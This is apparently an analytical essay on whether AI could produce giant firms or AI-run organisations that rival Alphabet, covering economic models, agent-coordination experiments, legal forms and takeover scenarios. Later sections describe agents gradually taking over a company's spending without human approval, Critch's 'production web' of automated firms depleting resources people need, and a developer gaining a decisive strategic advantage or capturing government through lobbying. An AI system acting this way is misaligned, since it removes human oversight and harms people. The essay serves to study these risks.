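In a very large market, the jump to a giant firm happens when AI coordination (c) rises above 1. A large firm's cost of producing a quantity Q is then roughly proportional to Q^(1 ÷ c), so doubling output less than doubles the cost. One firm can therefore undercut any group of smaller ones, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures market concentration, approaches its maximum of 10,000. When c is below 1, the largest firm's market share approaches zero as the market grows.

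The threshold is sharp in an infinitely large market, but just above it the giant firm's cost advantage is small. With c at 1.1, two equal firms would spend about 6.5% more than one firm to produce the same total. Many customers would pay that much more for a second supplier or a slightly different product. With c at 1.5, two firms would spend 26% more, which is much harder to overcome.

The giant firm then needs fewer agents as c rises, because customers will buy only so much. Suppose that m agents can make m^c units and customers want no more than a million. The firm would need about 518,000 agents with c at 1.05, 100,000 at 1.2 and 10,000 at 1.5. It would still supply the whole market, so its falling number of agents would be no guide to its power.

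Imas and colleagues assume that the giant firm only breaks even, because an outsider could take over the whole industry if it charged more. They also expect regulation, competing AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent such extreme concentration in practice. In the model, human firms can also survive in small markets, where there isn't enough demand to make scale worthwhile.

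### When every firm can rent the same AI

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume a different kind of organisation and find no giant firm. In their model, workers attempt problems and ask an expert about the ones they can't solve. If workers solve a fraction z on their own, and each question takes a fraction h of the expert's working time, one expert can support

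n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. If a question takes a tenth of the expert's time and workers solve 80% of problems, the expert can support 50 of them. If they solve 90%, the expert can support 100. Better workers therefore allow larger teams, but the expert's time always sets a limit.

In this model, every firm can rent the same AI at the same price, and human time is scarcer than compute. Firms have at most two layers and never use AI in both, because an AI expert would have no knowledge that the AI workers lacked and so couldn't help them. An AI-only firm is therefore a single agent working alone.

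The effect on human teams depends on how much the AI knows. When the AI has the knowledge of an ordinary worker, some people move from routine work to expert roles. The best experts then lead smaller teams, because the people they used to supervise knew more than the AI. When the AI has the knowledge of an expert, some human experts return to routine work, and those who remain experts lead larger teams.

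Under competition, the gains go to whoever has the scarcest skill. Suppose an expert who can solve 95% of problems supervises 50 agents that can each solve 80%. Together they produce 47.5 units. Renting the agents costs 40, because each could earn 0.8 working alone, so the expert receives the remaining 7.5, compared with 0.95 for working alone. The firm itself makes no profit, and a rival expert could rent the same agents.

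The two models reach different conclusions because Ide and Talamàs allow no gain from putting identical agents together, while Imas and colleagues allow one that can keep growing. Neither model shows which assumption is right.

Hadfield and Koh discuss how a firm could also grow large by entering many industries instead of dominating one. Skills that an AI learns in insurance might transfer to banking, and lower coordination costs would let one company run both businesses. They cite a model in which, as coordination costs fall, a few firms that operate across industries suddenly replace many specialised ones. Such a company could have enormous revenue with only a modest share of each market. Market concentration measures would understate its size, and it might have little market power.

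### The dispute over natural monopoly

Whether firms that use AI grow large is a separate question from whether one developer ends up supplying all the AI. The second question depends on whether AI models are a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the market more cheaply than two:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar case and called for regulators to act early. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. More customers also provide more data for improving the model.

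Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs should be compared with demand. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, which leaves room for several developers. They also argue that copying a leader is cheap. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. By one estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a follower two years behind would pay an eighth as much.

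They also doubt the argument about user data. Developers now improve models largely by letting them practise in virtual environments where software can check the answers, so skilled engineers matter more than a large number of users. This weakens Hadfield and Koh's feedback loop but may not eliminate it. An agent that runs thousands of real businesses would encounter problems that its developer could turn into new practice environments, while a rival without customers would have to invent those problems.

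The comparison with training costs looks weaker at the end of 2026, because one model's training run is a small part of what a developer spends to stay competitive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went on research and training, that half equalled 29% of revenue, compared with the roughly 8% that Goldstein and Salib's GPT-5 figures imply. Several developers can still cover fixed costs that high in a large enough market, but fewer than could cover lower ones.

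The argument about followers has held up better, since Chinese developers remain only months behind in some fields. But open models make up a small share of US business use and an even smaller share of spending, so customers evidently pay a lot for the newest closed models. Followers probably limit how long a leader can charge high prices for a given ability but leave it with most of its revenue.

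The legal scholar Barnett (2026) also sees little basis for antitrust action yet, because large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm may lack market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues and immense power, but very thin profit margins and no monopoly. This is consistent if power includes more than control over prices. A company that can't charge more than its rivals may still decide where to build data centres or what its agents tell a billion people.

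Their essay covers only the market for models, so it doesn't rule out the giant firm that Imas and colleagues describe. With coordination above 1, one firm can produce any large quantity more cheaply than two, which is the definition of a natural monopoly. Five developers could compete fiercely to rent out agents while a single customer used those agents to take over an industry.

### Testing whether agents coordinate

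By current estimates, teams of AI agents lose much of their potential output to coordination. Imas and colleagues cite work by Ord (2026) in which a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, where a power of 1 would mean no coordination losses. A hundred agents would then achieve as much as 9 to 23 working without such losses. These estimates leave out speed, and a company may be willing to pay a hundred agents to finish in a day what one would finish in a month.

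*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows how agents can interfere with one another. It tested 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource, and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had an agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

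Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. That is about 2.6 active agents in the small teams and 1.6 in the large ones, although the two sizes used different scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of active agents rose only from about 3.3 to 4.

Adding a team leader instructed to rank jobs by value helped a great deal. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent, but the largest teams still didn't. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a full clinic. Clearer booking rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Much of the teams' earlier shortfall in that setting came from the agents' instructions rather than a fixed limit on coordination.

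Agents serving different people resemble separate customers more than employees of one firm. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) are more like a company because they share a goal. The study compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and usually repeated each test about 30 times. The task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, which was impossible.

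A more capable model doesn't reliably make a better team. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models.

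In the sepsis task, agents tended to stay within their own assignments. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of it in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

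Software that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams mostly chose a different balance between safety and cost, and these gaps don't measure lost output. The experiment is better evidence of the problem, familiar from large human companies, of everyone completing an assigned part and nobody taking responsibility for the whole. It covered only Claude models.

The remedies in both experiments were managers, written rules and clear authority, which also cost human firms money. AI managers are cheap to add, so the best size for a firm could be considerably larger. There would still be a limit on size unless output per agent kept rising as the firm grew.

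Whether AI leads to one giant firm or many small ones depends on whether output grows faster than the number of agents. Imas and colleagues suggest measuring how output changes with the number of identical agents while compute per agent stays the same. If 10,000 agents produced more than ten times as much as 1,000, and 100,000 more than ten times as much as 10,000, a single firm would have a growing advantage in any market large enough to use that many agents. By comparison, the standard team in the sepsis task had nine agents, and the teams sharing the computing budget served at most sixteen researchers.

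## What an AI-run organisation would need to equal a large technology firm

Even a company whose AI agents coordinated perfectly would need customers, computing capacity and money to grow as large as Alphabet. It would also need governments willing to let it operate and a legal form that let it own property and sign contracts. The legal form is the easiest of these to get, because company law in some places is permissive.

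### Revenue and customers

Alphabet's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $510 billion a year. Suppose an AI-run business earns $1 million a year and grows tenfold every year. The number of years it needs to reach $500 billion is

n = log₁₀(500 billion ÷ 1 million) ≈ 5.7

If Alphabet kept growing by 25% a year in the meantime, the business would need 6.3 years to catch up.

Anthropic grew tenfold in 2025, which Epoch AI calls the fastest growth ever for a company of its size. Few businesses could match that for one year, let alone six. Reaching $500 billion would take 12 years at threefold annual growth and 19 years at twofold. The last year of tenfold growth would be by far the hardest, because the business would have to add $450 billion of sales. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion and its growth had slowed to less than fivefold a year.

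The $1 million starting point is also generous. If sales averaged $10 each, Andon Labs' café in Stockholm was taking in less than $36,500 a year by November. Starting from $36,500 would add about 1.4 years at tenfold annual growth, but the café's sales had been falling.

To earn $500 billion a year, an organisation would need $500 from each of a billion people, or $5 million from each of 100,000 companies. Reaching that many people isn't enough by itself. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, but its annualised third-quarter revenue comes to only about $33 per user, including what businesses pay.

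### Compute and capital

An organisation that rents access to another company's model, as Andon Market does, needs no chips of its own. But the model's developer can raise the price or withdraw the model. To avoid that risk, the organisation would have to train its own models, which takes many chips.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the cost. It paid about $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The average of the two is 1.05 million, so the yearly cost of each was

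$16 billion ÷ 1.05 million ≈ $15,000

At that price, a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 would cost about $18 billion a year to rent. Renting as many chips as Google owned, around 5 million H100-equivalents, would cost about $75 billion a year.

These figures are probably too low. If OpenAI's fleet grew by the same percentage every month, its average size was only about 900,000, which would raise the estimated cost of Anthropic's fleet to $21 billion. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would raise the earlier estimate for Anthropic's fleet to about $23 billion and the $21 billion estimate to about $27 billion.

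A newcomer in a hurry might pay even more. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Even if that part were as large as Colossus 1, the price would be about $25,000 a year for each H100-equivalent.

A business that spent all of its $1 million revenue on chips could rent about 50 H100-equivalents at 2026 prices. If its revenue grew tenfold a year, it could not afford a fleet the size of Anthropic's in 2025 until its fifth year, and would have to use other companies' models until then.

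An AI-run organisation would also have to pay for computing capacity before its new customers paid for the service. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly 60% of its revenue. With similar costs, a business growing from $1 billion to $10 billion in annual revenue within a year would need about $6 billion of capacity, six times its starting revenue. Its profits couldn't cover that, so it would need investors or lenders.

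Investors have bought billions of dollars of non-voting shares in Anthropic, so some will fund a company they can't control. But they knew who ran Anthropic and could take those people to court. An organisation with no people in charge would probably also find it harder to get the guarantees that Anthropic's lenders relied on.

### What the law allows

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has this status yet. Companies have it, however, and software can direct a company. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which are run partly by software rules, but the legal person is still the organisation rather than the software.

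The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an ordinary US limited liability company (LLC) can serve the same purpose. Someone sets up the company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow the software's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. Under a widely used model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern explained on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that the operating agreement can change this default. New York's law sets a limit of 180 days and also allows a different period to be set in the agreement.

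LoPucki (2021) accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that Bayern's method can give an algorithm legal personhood. Other lawyers doubt that a company can survive without members. The founder might get around this by creating two companies, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. A court might still reject either arrangement.

The corporation, the usual form for a large US company, has stricter rules. According to Arbel and colleagues, Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. An AI-run corporation there would need people on its board, although they could approve whatever the agents proposed.

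If an AI-run company harms someone, the victim can sue the company but can collect only what it owns. The victim might also have a claim against the people who set it up or failed to supervise it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for AI systems would let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". It adds that software can already make contracts on people's behalf, so commerce doesn't require AI personhood.

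Supporters of a new legal form disagree about who should own it. Brensing (2026) proposes limited legal personhood for autonomous AI systems and is preparing a trial using limited companies in the EU. Arbel and colleagues would keep human owners. In their "A-corp", AI agents run the company, and every official action needs a digital certificate that identifies the company. The owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The company would pay damages from its own assets, which gives agents that need those assets a reason to be careful.

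That incentive is weak when the possible harm is much larger than the company's assets. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million could earn $200,000 from an action that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the company can't lose much more than $1 million, so its own expected loss is only about $10,000 and it would profit by going ahead. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem if insurers charged risky companies more.

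### Three ways to reach that size

An AI-run organisation could start as a new business, develop inside an existing AI developer, or emerge as a network of automated companies.

| Route | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Who could stop it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New business | agents in charge from the start | few customers and little money | its owner, bank or model supplier |
| AI developer that automates its management | existing revenue, chips and customers | people may keep control | its directors and controlling shareholders |
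| Many automated firms | no firm has to become huge | the firms may not act together | governments acting together |

The new business is the easiest to stop. Its bank could close its account, or its model supplier could cut off its access. If it grew, its customers and creditors would have more to lose from its closure, and some might oppose shutting it down.

An existing developer is much more likely to reach Alphabet's size because it needs only to keep growing while agents take over its management. Agents could take over gradually. They might first draft budgets that managers revise, then draft budgets that managers nearly always approve, and finally spend most of the money without asking. The directors would sign the accounts throughout, so no legal event would mark when the company became AI-run.

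Directors could halt the process, but competition would give them a reason not to. If a rival's agents could agree a chip contract in an hour, a developer whose committees took a week might lose the chips. Alphabet could automate its own management in the same way, and the AI-run organisation would then already be a large technology firm.

The third route comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In his "production web" scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff and finds more profitable decisions, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need human-run suppliers. They sell people cheap goods for a while, but eventually use up land, water and other resources that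 people need to survive.

Regulators find it hard to object at first because competition cases often depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. Directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. In one scenario, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow quickly, so stricter countries relax their own rules to keep up.

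Critch's main argument is that stopping one company would not stop the process, because a competitor would take its place. In his stories, the outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic risks, which no single actor intends and for which responsibility is hard to assign.

The usual measures could miss a production web entirely. Suppose it had 1,000 firms with $500 million of revenue each. Their combined revenue would match Alphabet's, but each firm would be far below the EU's turnover threshold for gatekeepers. If the firms shared one market equally, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be just 10. Combined revenue could also exaggerate the web's importance. If 80% of the firms' sales were to one another, only $100 billion would come from outside.

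A web of firms that size would not necessarily have Alphabet's power over others. Alphabet alone can decide to stop supplying a customer, whereas 1,000 competing firms would have to agree to do so. The scenario also depends on governments losing track of businesses that need land, factories and electricity, all of which are hard to hide. Critch's strongest reply is that a government might see what was happening but still be afraid to give up the jobs and income.

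### Whether a small lead in AI research can grow

An AI developer could overtake Alphabet much faster if better AI sped up its research, producing still better AI and widening its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project only months ahead might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. In later slides, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers kept their work secret, but only a few months ahead if they were open.

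*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) discusses an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Matching Alphabet's revenue would require far less growth, since output worth $1 billion would have to increase only 500-fold.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull ahead even if it innovated more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would always have more ideas to work with than they did. He thought that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the rest of the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. He put the chance of a single project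 gaining such an advantage at 30% or more.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of secret ideas with the time rivals would need to catch up:

lead in years = secret ideas ÷ ideas that rivals gain each year

A leader with 100 secret ideas is one year ahead of rivals that gain 100 ideas a year. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times faster and the leader's stock of secrets grows to 150, its lead shrinks to about eight weeks, because its rivals now gain 1,000 ideas a year. Even so, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a rapid acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage.

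Keeping discoveries secret also means giving up sales. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years, and noted that DeepMind was then losing around $1 billion a year. Anthropic now spends about $70 billion a year, and the share sale brought its cash and available credit to about $265 billion. That would last less than four years with no revenue and the same costs. A developer could make the money last longer by serving fewer customers, but it would earn and learn less from them.

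The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any project will get so far ahead. He argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements spread across many organisations. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) likens the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry. To test whether AI advances in unusually large jumps, he proposed checking whether a few AI papers receive a larger share of their field's citations than the leading papers in other fields do.

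In his later *Foom Update*, Hanson observed that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. Leads still seem short in 2026, since Chinese developers are only months behind in some fields. But Hanson also relied on AI systems having done almost nothing to improve themselves. That is no longer true, because AI now writes most of the leading developers' code. If AI speeds up every developer equally, Kokotajlo's correction implies that leads will shorten. They could grow if one developer kept much better research tools to itself.

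Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, turns the dispute into a mathematical model, although it compares two economies, not two companies. Let x be the leader's advantage in technology and z its advantage in putting the technology to use. When chips are plentiful, the basic feedback is

dx ÷ dt = −ax + βz and dz ÷ dt = −bz + ρx

Here a and b are the rates at which the two advantages fade, β is how much the leader learns from use, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. Even if both advantages fade by themselves, the lead grows when βρ is greater than ab. With a and b both at 0.2, the lead disappears if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grows if they are both 0.3. A lead can therefore compound even if AI never speeds up its own development.

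Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, and the follower caught up in only about 20% of them. In 96% of the runs where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, the leader's technological advantage could also grow by itself. Sytsma drew that advantage's own growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in more than 60% of the runs. A narrower range would have let the follower catch up more often, so the 20% figure is not a forecast.

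### When governments could still intervene

A government might find it easier to act against an AI-run company than against Alphabet, because closing a company with few employees eliminates few jobs. Bostrom expected security concerns to give governments a strong reason to nationalise a leading project. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He thought AI was better suited to producing things than to fighting, which also takes soldiers and equipment.

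Kokotajlo agrees that a company is unlikely to defeat the US government in a war, but he worries that it could take control of the government through lobbying and activism that AI makes more effective. The AI industry's record so far gives this worry only limited support. The industry failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, although it has had more success with the president.

Intervention may also come too late. Sytsma tested what happened when the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own before trying to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where technological leads faded by themselves, but in only 12% of the runs where the leads grew. A government dealing with a company on its own territory has more options, since it can also tax the company, take it to court or cut off its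 electricity.

Governments may still hesitate to restrain their own developers if foreign ones carry on. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, according to Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to avoid a race. Transparency would make it harder for a developer to gain a secret lead. It would do less to prevent a production web, which could grow from software that any company can buy.
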